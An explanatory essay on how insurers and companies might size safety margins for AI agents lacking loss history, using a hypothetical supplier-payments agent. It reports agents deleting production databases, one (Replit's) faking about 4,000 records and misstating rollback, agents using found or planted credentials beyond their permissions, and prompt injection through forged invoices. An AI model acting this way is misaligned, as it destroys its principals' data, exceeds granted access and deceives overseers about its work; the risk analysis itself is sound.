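# Setting safety margins for new kinds of AI deployment that have no loss history

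## What a safety margin is and why AI agents lack a loss record

A safety margin is the gap between what a system will probably have to bear and the most it can bear. Engineers build margins into bridges and lifts, and insurers hold capital for much the same purpose. Developers and insurers now have to decide how large a margin to leave around AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Agents already pay invoices, change databases and write to customers, but there is hardly any record of how often they cause losses or how large those losses are.

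If a floor beam will carry at most 10 tonnes and an engineer chooses one that breaks at 25 tonnes, the factor of safety, which is the ratio of strength to load, is 2.5 and the margin is 15 tonnes. The spare strength allows for unexpected crowds, misuse and rust. How much the building needs depends on how well the engineer knows the load and the beam's strength. Steelmakers have broken many sample bars, builders have loaded floors for centuries, and building codes use that experience to set required minimums. Engineers ask for more spare strength when the material or the load is less familiar.

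An AI agent's safety margin is the difference between the harm people expect from a deployment and the harm that its limits, reviews and reserves can absorb. Agents have no published breaking load from which to calculate this margin. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent will make 200,000 payments a year, averaging $400 each, from an account that holds $2 million. Before launch, the company ran the agent through 3,000 simulated payments and found no wrongful payments, meaning payments to the wrong recipient, for the wrong amount, or for a bill the company did not owe. Each payment is a tool call, which is an action an agent takes through outside software.

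This hypothetical company can build its margin in several ways. A limit caps what the agent may send in one payment or one day. A review requires a person to check some payments, perhaps the large ones or those to new suppliers. A reserve is money the company sets aside for losses that still occur, and insurance transfers part of the remaining loss to another company for a price. Each of these measures has a drawback. Tight limits hold up legitimate payments, for example, and a clerk who reviews every payment is doing most of the work the agent was meant to take over. The developer who sets the agent's permissions and any insurer the company asks for a quote must therefore decide, as the beam engineer does, how much margin is enough given how well anyone knows the load.

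### How insurance turns a record into a price

Insurers normally start from a loss history, the record of past claims or losses. To interpret it, they need to know the exposure, which is the amount of activity that can produce a loss. Motor insurers often measure exposure in car-years, where one car-year is one car insured for one year. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per unit of exposure.

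Suppose an insurer is about to cover 10,000 cars for a year. Over the past five years, similar cars produced 2,500 claims in 50,000 car-years, at an average cost of $6,000. The frequency is 2,500 ÷ 50,000 = 0.05 claims per car-year, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300 per car, or $3 million in total. The premium, the price the policyholder pays, has to be higher than that. If the insurer adds $90 for running costs and $30 as a risk load, which pays for uncertainty on top of the expected loss, the premium is $420 per car. The policy will usually also set a retention (called the excess or deductible in car insurance), which is the part of a loss the policyholder bears first, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

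The arrangement works because the insurer pools the risk of many drivers. A single driver faces a small chance of a $6,000 bill and cannot sensibly budget for it. The insurer expects 500 claims from its 10,000 cars. If accidents are independent, the standard deviation of that count is about 22, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the number of claims will fall between 456 and 544. With 100 cars, the insurer would expect 5 claims and could easily see 1 or 9. The spread grows with the square root of the number of cars, while premium income grows in proportion to the number of cars.

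The calculation depends heavily on losses being independent. A hailstorm that dents 2,000 of the cars in one afternoon invalidates it, which is one reason insurers buy reinsurance, or insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can offset the storm's losses with premiums from regions the storm missed.

### Why the method breaks down for agents

The motor calculation relies on 2,500 past claims and on the assumption that next year's cars and drivers will resemble those of the last five years. An insurer that tries the same calculation for the payments agent faces four difficulties: there are few recorded claims, the technology changes faster than claims arrive, deployments of the same model differ widely, and most deployments depend on a handful of models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses all four. Insurers, AI researchers and lawyers contributed to the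 study. Its lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market that the study recommends insurers build.

AI agents may have few recorded claims even if they cause many accidents. Agents often fail without crashing, and Trout and colleagues point out that an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results. A duplicate payment might go unnoticed until an audit. Many disputes end in private settlements, and lawsuits can take years. The study puts AI-related suits by US consumers at about 800 in 2025, up 140% from the year before, which implies about 330 in 2024. That record is short and covers every kind of AI complaint, most of which probably don't help insurers price the risk of a payment error. When an insurer pays for an agent's mistake, it may well record the loss as an ordinary cyber or professional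 liability claim, because most cover for agents is in policies that do not mention AI. Insurers that now exclude AI losses will have no paid claims for them to record.

Even a well-publicised failure can be hard to turn into data. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by the actuary James Li, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was not easy to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li attributes the difficulty of pricing such risks to thin audit trails and to behaviour that varies from one run to the next. Severity is also hard to measure, since a deleted inbox has no obvious price.

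AI capabilities can change greatly before an insurance claim is settled. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, the length grows about tenfold during a one-year policy and about a hundredfold over two years, and a disputed claim can easily stay open for two years.

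METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An insurer worried about stale claims cares mainly about the doubling time, which is the more reliable of these results.

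None of this gives an error rate for the payments agent. An agent that paid only half its invoices correctly would be useless, and METR does not report horizons at 99% success because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. By METR's measure, making 200,000 payments is a short task repeated 200,000 times, not one long task. The trend does mean that the system covered by next year's policy may be very different from the one behind last year's claims, even if the product name is the same.

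AI incidents may be getting rarer per use but more severe. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage between 2023 and 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. The researchers concede that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also argue that the worst losses are growing. A typical incident in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing over false statements by Google's AI search feature, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts at stake. Neither system was strictly an agent, and a few lawsuits do not establish a trend. But if both observations hold for agents, an insurer relying on old claims would overestimate frequency and underestimate severity, and there is no reason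 to expect the two errors to cancel.

**Differences between deployments.** Motor insurers can pool loss data because family cars are much alike, and age and driving record explain much of the difference between drivers. Knowing which model runs an AI agent explains much less, because the harm depends on the agent's tools, its permissions and the people supervising it. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to hide the loss. That incident reveals little about an agent that can only pay approved suppliers, even if the same model runs both.

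Two deployments that look alike on an application form can differ in risk because of their safeguards. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that handle financial advice, only one of which has strong output filters and human oversight. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied dramatically among models of similar capability and age, apparently in large part because of their safeguards. The experiment compared different models, so it is better evidence that safeguards matter than that deployments of a single model differ in risk.

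If an insurer cannot see such differences, it has to charge everyone a price near the average. Careful companies then find the price too high and don't buy, which leaves the careless ones, for whom it is a bargain, and raises the average loss among customers. Economists call this adverse selection. It also biases the loss history, because the claims come from unusually careless customers.

**Dependence on the same few models.** Three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one provider's model can affect thousands of policyholders at once. Human staff also make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, but no single update changes them all at the same time. Like a hailstorm, a faulty model update can cause many losses together, but it isn't limited to one region. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for losses to many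 policyholders at once from a shared cause. If all of a reinsurer's client insurers cover users of the same model, the reinsurer may have no unaffected business to offset those losses.

Dependence on the same model also weakens any loss record that builds up. Ten thousand cars that go a year without a serious accident provide roughly ten thousand separate pieces of evidence. Ten thousand companies that run the same model for a year without a serious loss provide far fewer, at least about faults in the model itself, because they would all share any rare flaw that nobody has triggered yet.

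### Risk, uncertainty and what can stand in for a record

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where someone can measure the odds, from "uncertainty", where nobody can. A standard illustration uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, even when they have no reason to think the other one is worse. The motor insurer's book is close to the known urn, while the payments agent is more like the undisclosed one, and its odds also keep changing.

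Instead of refusing the bet, a bettor facing the undisclosed urn can draw a few balls, find out who filled the urn, compare it with others from the same source, or keep her stake small. Similarly, when a new kind of AI deployment has no claims history, there are other ways to learn about the odds of a loss.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. In the industry's early decades, insurers had very little accident data and estimated about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years. A government report of the time put the rate fifty times lower, at one in 20,000. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. But this is a single success, picked by people who want insurers to enter the AI market, and an estimate of the right order of magnitude can still be wrong by enough to ruin a thinly funded insurer. The study puts the cycle of development,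 deployment and learning from service at about 50 years for nuclear plants and about eight months for AI agents, so an estimate for an agent will go stale much sooner, though evidence for correcting it should also arrive sooner.

For the payments agent, the 3,000 simulated payments are draws from the urn, though they don't come from live invoices. The company can find out how often its own clerks used to pay the wrong supplier, which would give it a base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a known population of similar cases. It can also pay specialists to try to trick the agent with forged invoices. If the odds are still vague, the company can leave a wider margin, as the engineer does with unfamiliar steel. Even without any loss history, the company knows that the agent cannot send out more than the $2 million in the account until somebody refills it.

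## Counting what is exposed and how large a loss could be

The payments agent makes 200,000 payments a year averaging $400, or about $80 million in total. Nearly all of that money should reach the right suppliers, so the total doesn't measure how much the company could lose. To set a safety margin, the company has to work out what the agent can access, how often it acts, and how much one failure would cost. It can work out much of this without claims data because it chose the agent's permissions.

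### Listing what the agent can reach

An exposure inventory lists the features of a deployment that could turn a mistake into a loss. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends that insurers start with one that covers the use case and sector, the number of users, transaction volume, the agent's autonomy, its permission to change outside systems, its links to physical equipment, and how much depends on its decisions. For a single agent, six entries cover most of these features.

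| Entry | What to write down | The payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every outside program the agent can call | Invoice inbox, supplier records, bank transfers |
| Permissions | What each tool lets it do, and up to what amount | Pay any supplier, with no cap below the balance |
| Assets within reach | Money, data and systems it could damage | $2 million in cash, suppliers' bank details |
| Reversibility | Who can undo each action, and how fast | The company can ask for a transfer back but cannot force its return |
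| Volume | Actions per year and their value | 200,000 payments, $80 million |
| Sources of text | Everyone whose words the agent reads | Anyone who can email an invoice |

The last entry is easy to overlook. Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an invoice and the agent may obey it, which security researchers call prompt injection. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an applicant's staff know the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers, namely reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The payments agent has all three, so a forged invoice could lead it to use private supplier records and make a transfer without any other system being involved.

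Zhu also sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy:

1. Assistants, such as chatbots, only produce text or code.
2. Tool-enabled copilots look things up and prepare actions, but a person approves the important ones.
3. Autonomous digital agents carry out transactions, change files and write to outsiders themselves.
4. Multi-agent systems divide a goal among several agents that delegate to one another.
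5. Cyber-physical agents control robots, vehicles, buildings or industrial equipment.

The payments agent is at the third level. For an insurer, the largest step is probably from the second level to the third, because a copilot's bad suggestion causes no loss until a person accepts it. The levels describe the kind of authority an agent has and are a poor guide to the amount at stake, since a robot vacuum cleaner would be at the fifth level but could not cause a $2 million loss.

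### What coding agents have deleted

Deletions by coding agents are among the best-documented agent losses so far, and they show why permissions and reversibility belong in the inventory. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database that held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents. The agent told the application's owner that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data, as Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

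Kaya and colleagues describe two more cases from 2026. In February an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club used an outdated file when it ran a command that tears down cloud systems, and it deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. In April an agent at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform, hit a credential error during a task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

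PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its production database. The hosting company, Railway, let a single call erase both without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS started to rebuild its records by hand, but Railway eventually recovered the data from its own backups. In all three cases the data survived because somebody held a copy that the agent could not delete. A backup that the agent can delete with its credentials should count as an asset at risk.

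Later reports give less detail, and some describe losses that nobody fully reversed. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly erased a developer's work in September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces that loss to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. The costliest case may be in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, which describes an agent with access to a production server wiping months of work.

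Kaya and colleagues also ran experiments to find out what determines how much damage is done. In one, they scripted 22 typical mistakes on four relational databases with no AI involved. Restoring the minimum backup that each vendor recommends recovered every protected row that was lost. In another, six small open-weight models worked through tasks with built-in hazards on nine database systems, without prepared backups. The share of trials with permanent loss ranged from zero of 432 on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. These figures cannot serve as failure rates for ordinary use, because the researchers put the hazards there deliberately and because the agent destroyed only a spare copy of one table in more than half of the loss trials.

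Restricting permissions left the loss of original rows almost unchanged on four of the systems. Between a third and slightly over half of that loss came from deletions that injected text had requested, which the restricted agents still had permission to make. The researchers had also planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. Restricted agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make changes that their own account did not allow. An inventory should therefore include any credentials the agent could find, as well as those the company gave it.

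None of this requires an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of 547 confirmed failures from public issue trackers, found that the most consequential ones occurred during ordinary tasks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events, of which 92 were safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of those led to actual harm. That proportion is high mainly because failures that harm nobody rarely become public. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses out of their analysis because too few records included them.

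### Choosing a unit of activity

Insurers often use a company's revenue or headcount as a rough measure of exposure, and it is especially rough for AI agents. Two companies with revenue of $500 million would look equally exposed, even if one uses AI to summarise internal documents and the other lets it pay every bill. Revenue also doesn't track changes in a company's AI use. Trout and colleagues have heard from business partners that usage jumps when a pilot goes into production, which can happen in the middle of a policy year while revenue barely changes.

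Usage can be counted in model requests, tokens (the word fragments that models process) or tool calls. It follows activity much more closely, and insurers may eventually price on it. But most tool calls are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Nearly half were for software engineering.

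The sample covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. Because the researchers sampled individual calls, long coding jobs with hundreds of small edits count for more than short jobs that end in one consequential step, like the payments agent's. If that agent makes ten tool calls per invoice and the last one sends the money, 10% of its calls are hard to reverse, more than twelve times the share in Anthropic's sample. An insurer that priced the agent's coverage per tool call, at a rate suited to coding agents, would charge far too little.

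A better unit is the action that can cause the loss, which for this agent is a payment. The company should record both the number and the value of payments, because 200,000 payments of $400 and 200 payments of $400,000 both total $80 million but carry very different risks. It should also record how many payments a person approves, since that can change while the agent's permissions stay the same. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who have completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they haven't simply stopped watching, but an interruption may come too late to stop a bank transfer.

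### Estimating what one failure costs

Even without claims involving AI agents, people know what many of the same mistakes cost when humans or ordinary software make them. Trout and colleagues point out that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does so, and they argue the same for data breaches and bad financial advice. The payments company can look up what earlier misdirected payments cost after recoveries, including the staff time spent chasing the money.

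Comparisons for larger losses have to come from elsewhere. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collects 31 public events to check the scale of its severity estimates. The smallest amounts include the $812 at stake when Air Canada's chatbot misstated a fare policy. The largest include the $460 million that Knight Capital lost in 2012 through a faulty release of trading software, and the $2.3 billion projected cost of a cyberattack on the payments firm Change Healthcare. Few of these events involved an AI agent. They can be used to gauge how large such losses can get, but not how often agents will cause them.

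Cost figures borrowed from human errors will be too low if an agent can repeat an error many more times before anyone notices. A clerk who saves the wrong bank details for a supplier might pay one or two bills before a colleague spots the problem, but an agent could pay that supplier's whole backlog within minutes.

Red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a system fail badly, helps estimate the worst case. The specialists might send the payments agent a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks, then see how much money they can extract. That amount is a minimum for the worst case, because a more skilful attacker might take more, although Trout and colleagues regard red teaming as a way to bound the upper end of severity. The agent's permissions set the maximum. If a red team diverts $60,000 and the account holds $2 million, the most an attacker could take at once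 lies between those figures, and a cautious company would plan for the higher one.

The average loss is hard to estimate when a few rare losses account for much of the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. For financial tasks, Xu and colleagues assume that losses follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. With their settings, the median loss is about $163,000, the average is $501,000, and the costliest tenth of losses accounts for 59% of the total amount lost. An insurer that has seen ten such claims has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of having seen none from that costliest tenth. Its average would then probably be much too low, and the insurer could not tell this from the ten claims.

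Trout and colleagues warn that if the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail, a single loss can exceed all of an insurer's other losses combined. Each new policy then adds more catastrophic risk than its premium covers, so pooling policies no longer protects the insurer as it does when insuring 10,000 cars.

Several signs suggest that the largest AI losses are growing. Besides the lawsuits against Air Canada and Google, Trout and colleagues cite wrongful-death suits over AI systems, each of which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also cite experiments in which AI systems' capabilities improved faster than their reliability. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. A failed task may now cost more than it used to, though the value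 of a task is not the same as the damage a failure can do.

The largest recorded loss would probably grow even if agents became no more dangerous, because people are using them more. If losses keep following the lognormal distribution above, a tenfold rise in the number of incidents typically makes the largest one about four times as large. There are too few public cases to separate this effect from a real increase in severity. An insurer that covers a growing number of agents would face larger worst losses under either explanation, while a single company with steady use would face them only if severity is increasing.

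### Pricing a task from its log

Xu and colleagues try to calculate exposure and severity together. The same action might be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another, so their unit is an "episode", which combines the customer, the task and a log of the agent's tool calls and messages (the trace).

The method first sorts each action in the log into a class, such as read, write, message, financial or delete. It then scores the action:

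*r = α × (w₁ s(β) + w₂ γ + w₃ δ + w₄ ε)*

Here α is the action's irreversibility, from 0 to 1, and β is its "blast radius", or how much it could affect. The function *s* maps β to the same range. The other terms are uncertainty about the action (γ), its place in the task (δ), and how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent from the log (ε). The weights *w* add up to 1 and depend on the type of work.

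Because the irreversibility term α multiplies everything else, a fully reversible action scores zero however broad or uncertain it is. The default α is 0 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a file with saved versions, 0.70 for a recoverable deletion, 0.90 for a committed financial transaction and 1 for a permanent deletion. α was also the most informative term in the paper's simulations. Without it, the correlation between the method's ranking of episodes and their true risk fell from 0.948 to 0.751.

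The score for the whole log, *R*, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions, so a single dangerous step can outweigh many safe ones. A standard S-shaped curve turns *R* into a probability of failure, *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)). The expected claim is then:

*L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

*S* is the size of the loss if one occurs, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the policy limit. The customer keeps a share ρ of the amount left after the deductible and limit are applied. *v* is a discount factor for doubt about whether the agent was to blame, and E is the average over possible values of *S*. Suppose a failure would cost $50,000, with a $2,000 deductible and a $30,000 limit. The loss above the deductible is $48,000, which the limit caps at $30,000. If *p* is 2%, *v* is 0.9 and ρ is 20%, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9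 × 0.8 × $30,000 = $432.

The paper works through a ten-step log in which a coding agent repairs a date parser and then runs a migration on a live database. The eight steps that only involve reading or testing score zero, the edit scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621. The paper calculates a failure probability of 22% by treating the migration alone as the risky tail. Its general settings require averaging the riskiest fifth of the steps, which would include the edit and give about 13%, lowering the price by more than a third.

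Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 episodes across four kinds of task. Charging every user of a product the same price produced an average pricing error of $17,700 per episode, and pricing each episode from its log and customer details reduced the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial deployments received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

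Part of this gain comes from how the simulation was built. No insurer's claims were available, so the simulation generated the "true" losses from assumed rules. For each episode, it drew a failure probability, multiplied it by an assumed average loss for that kind of task, and added noise to the same probability to produce the log's risk scores. The method then estimated losses from scores based on the same probability that set those losses. The mix of customers was also extreme, which put the flat price at a disadvantage. The assumptions imply an expected loss of about $75,000 for a financial episode and under $300 for a document one. The simulation shows that a single price fits such a mix badly, but it can't show that real logs predict real losses this well.

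The score gave a weaker signal on real logs. In a test on 5,000 logs of coding tasks, it scored 0.637 at separating failed tasks from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A less transparent machine-learning model reached 0.676. Failing a coding task is also different from causing a loss that somebody could claim for.

An expert audit gives some support for the labels. A second expert reviewed 300 real coding logs and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. But the expert could see each suggestion before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than independent labeling would. According to the paper, the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts.

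They also tested whether the scores could prevent losses. On 1,000 real coding logs, they simulated a policy of intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of intervening. The average loss among the worst 5% of episodes fell by 72%, to about $3,100, with intervention in 18.8% of episodes. A blanket rule that intervened on every deletion, database action or financial action stopped more episodes (25.7%) but left a higher average loss among the worst 5%, about $5,000. Charging a premium without intervening left these losses unchanged, since a premium only moves a loss to someone else. The savings depend on an assumption about how much of a loss an intervention prevents, not on observed prevention. The comparison between the two policies is probably more reliable than the 72% figure.

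**The method needs a narrow role.** A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which pricing from logs beats pricing by product. The advantage is at least the value of the extra information minus an estimation error, which shrinks as the insurer collects more episodes. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the number of log features the insurer must track. It also grows steeply with the largest possible claim, if the value of the information stays the same. A fixed role with a short list of tools keeps the number of features down. An agent that may do anything has no such list, so the theorem gives no number of past episodes that would be enough. The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent, but they aren't when a model update introduces the same fault everywhere.

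The payments agent has the kind of narrow role the method requires, but the default settings would not suit it. They assign a failure probability of 4.7% even to a log with a risk score of zero. If each payment is one episode, the 3,000 simulated payments should have produced at least 140 failures, but they produced none. Xu and colleagues intend users to refit the curve for each kind of work, and the company would have to do so before using any of the dollar figures.

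### What the payments agent could lose

The agent pays out about $219,000 a day, so the $2 million account holds roughly nine days of payments. A typical wrongful payment would cost the company $400, minus whatever it recovers. With no cap on single payments, one error or successful forgery could send out the full $2 million, which equals 5,000 average payments.

The average cost of a failure depends heavily on how often a wrongful payment empties the account. If one in 10,000 does and the rest cost $400 each, the average is about $600. If one in 1,000 does, the average is about $2,400, and more than 80% of that comes from an event the company may never see. The 3,000 simulated payments cannot show which figure is right because none of them was wrongful.

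The $2 million account balance is the most cash that can leave in one sudden failure, but slow errors can cost more. If the agent overpaid each invoice by 3% and staff kept refilling the account, the company would lose $2.4 million in a year without a single payment large enough to attract attention. The loss from a slow error depends on how long it goes unnoticed, so the company should start from the $80 million in yearly payments and estimate how much of it could be paid wrongly before the next audit. There could be further costs if a supplier stopped deliveries over an unpaid bill, or if the agent revealed other suppliers' bank details.

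## Choosing which past experience to compare with

The payments agent's permissions limit the size of most losses, but the company can't use them to estimate how often losses will happen. It needs a base rate for that, and because agents have almost no claims record, it must take one from another population of payments, programs or people, called the reference class. The choice of class matters because the same agent can look safer than a careful clerk in one comparison and far more dangerous in another.

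### One agent, many classes

The agent is accounting software, a substitute for a clerk, a system that criminals can send text to, and one of many products that run on the same language model. Wrongful payments presumably occur at a different rate in each of these classes, and no fact about the agent determines which rate applies to it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described it in 1866, pointing out that any individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes.

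Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1949 that forecasters use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule excludes "all software" but doesn't settle which class a company should use for an AI agent that pays suppliers. The class "agents that pay suppliers from an uncapped account using this year's model" is narrow but has no statistics. "Payments by our own clerks" and "payments by other companies' software" may both have statistics, but neither is narrower than the other.

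Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem, just as the frequency account does. The other accounts include the subjectivist one, which treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. If he is right, an underwriter who calls her 1% a personal judgement still has the problem, because her judgement will also depend on how she classifies the agent.

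Making many predictions does help. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that when two forecasting methods look equally good but disagree substantially on many cases, a modest amount of data from those cases is enough to improve at least one method. Repeating the process leaves two methods that roughly agree almost everywhere. For example, if the clerks' record and the software vendor's record imply very different error rates for payments to new suppliers, the company can audit a batch of those payments and correct whichever estimate is further off. The final figure may still be wrong for any particular payment. The strictest test of a class is that no way of subdividing it would reveal a different rate, and according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody can verify that with finite data.

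Auditing works for small errors because the agent makes 200,000 payments a year. A fraud that empties the account will probably happen once or never, so the company will have too few cases to audit. Its estimate of that risk will depend almost entirely on the reference class it chose.

### The case for an outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped to write a new school curriculum in Israel. The team members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar teams, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. He thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

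The first guesses came from what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project. An outside view is based instead on how similar projects turned out. The expert already knew those outcomes, but he didn't use them until somebody asked.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure he calls reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, collects the distribution of outcomes, and finds the new project's place in it. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed projects to set safety margins for British road schemes. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget should add 15% to the estimated cost, rising to 32% for a 20% risk and 45% for a 10% risk. The corresponding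 additions for rail are 40%, 57% and 68%, because rail projects have overrun by more.

In 2004, reviewers applied these figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail figure for a 20% risk gave £400 million.

The right addition also depends on who bears the loss. Flyvbjerg recommends accepting a 50% risk of overrun only for investors with many projects, who can use savings on some to cover overruns on others. For a project that stands alone, he recommends a risk of 10% to 20%. An insurer covering thousands of agents is in a similar position to the investor with many projects, as long as the agents' losses are independent. The payments company has only one agent, so it should plan more cautiously.

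Forecasting tournaments provide some further support. AI Impacts, a research group, reviewed a tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, advises forecasters to start from the outside view and then adjust for the details of the case. Most of the questions concerned political events less than a year away, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

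### Picking the class that suits you

A vendor can compare the payments agent with tired clerks at the end of the month, and an insurer that wants a higher premium can compare it with online banking fraud. People who argue about forecasts call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers one class with another and nobody has a rule for deciding between them. The tournament forecasters also had many classes to choose from, and they still seem to have benefited from using them. But the organisers scored them on accuracy, while a vendor earns money from sales.

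Flyvbjerg makes a similar distinction between optimism, which is an honest mistake, and strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. His method works well against optimism because honest planners welcome it. To counter misrepresentation, he wants independent reviewers, and he wants forecasters to bear the risk of their forecasts. For an AI agent, this suggests that someone who would pay for a bad choice, such as the insurer or the company's finance director, should pick the reference class, rather than the vendor.

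In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) makes a different complaint, that many so-called outside views have no statistics behind them. He argues that people use the term for things such as loose analogies, gut feelings and deference to experts, which then benefit undeservedly from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He describes an analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, because the sample can be small and the similarity weak. By that test, "an AI agent is like a new employee" is an analogy until somebody counts employees' errors in the same unit as the agent's. The company can do this with its own clerks' payments, but it is harder for most other proposed comparisons.

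According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), identifying the right class of past cases "involves both art and science", and collecting valid data on them is the hardest part of the work. Even Flyvbjerg, who supports the method, accepts that an outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent and that the choice of class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. For example, his British figures for IT projects, the category closest to AI agents, give only a range from 10% to 200%, with no probability distribution.

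### Five candidates for an AI agent

Insurers have experience with five kinds of loss that resemble an agent's in some way. The table compares them with the payments agent on five features that affect how often losses happen or how large they are. The entries are judgements, since nobody has yet scored these kinds of loss against a record of agent losses.

| Past experience | Predictability | Adversaries | Speed | Reversibility | Shared failure |
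|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments agent** | Can vary from run to run | Anyone who can email an invoice | Minutes | Depends on whoever received the money | All users of the same model |
| Cyber incidents | Depends on attackers' choices | Nearly always | Minutes to months | Backups restore data but not secrets | Users of common software or hosting |
| Professional software errors | Usually the same output for the same input | Seldom | Fast, until someone notices | Often good, from records | All customers on one release |
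| Employee mistakes and fraud | Varies by person, within familiar limits | Outside fraudsters and dishonest staff | The pace of office work | As for the agent | Rare |
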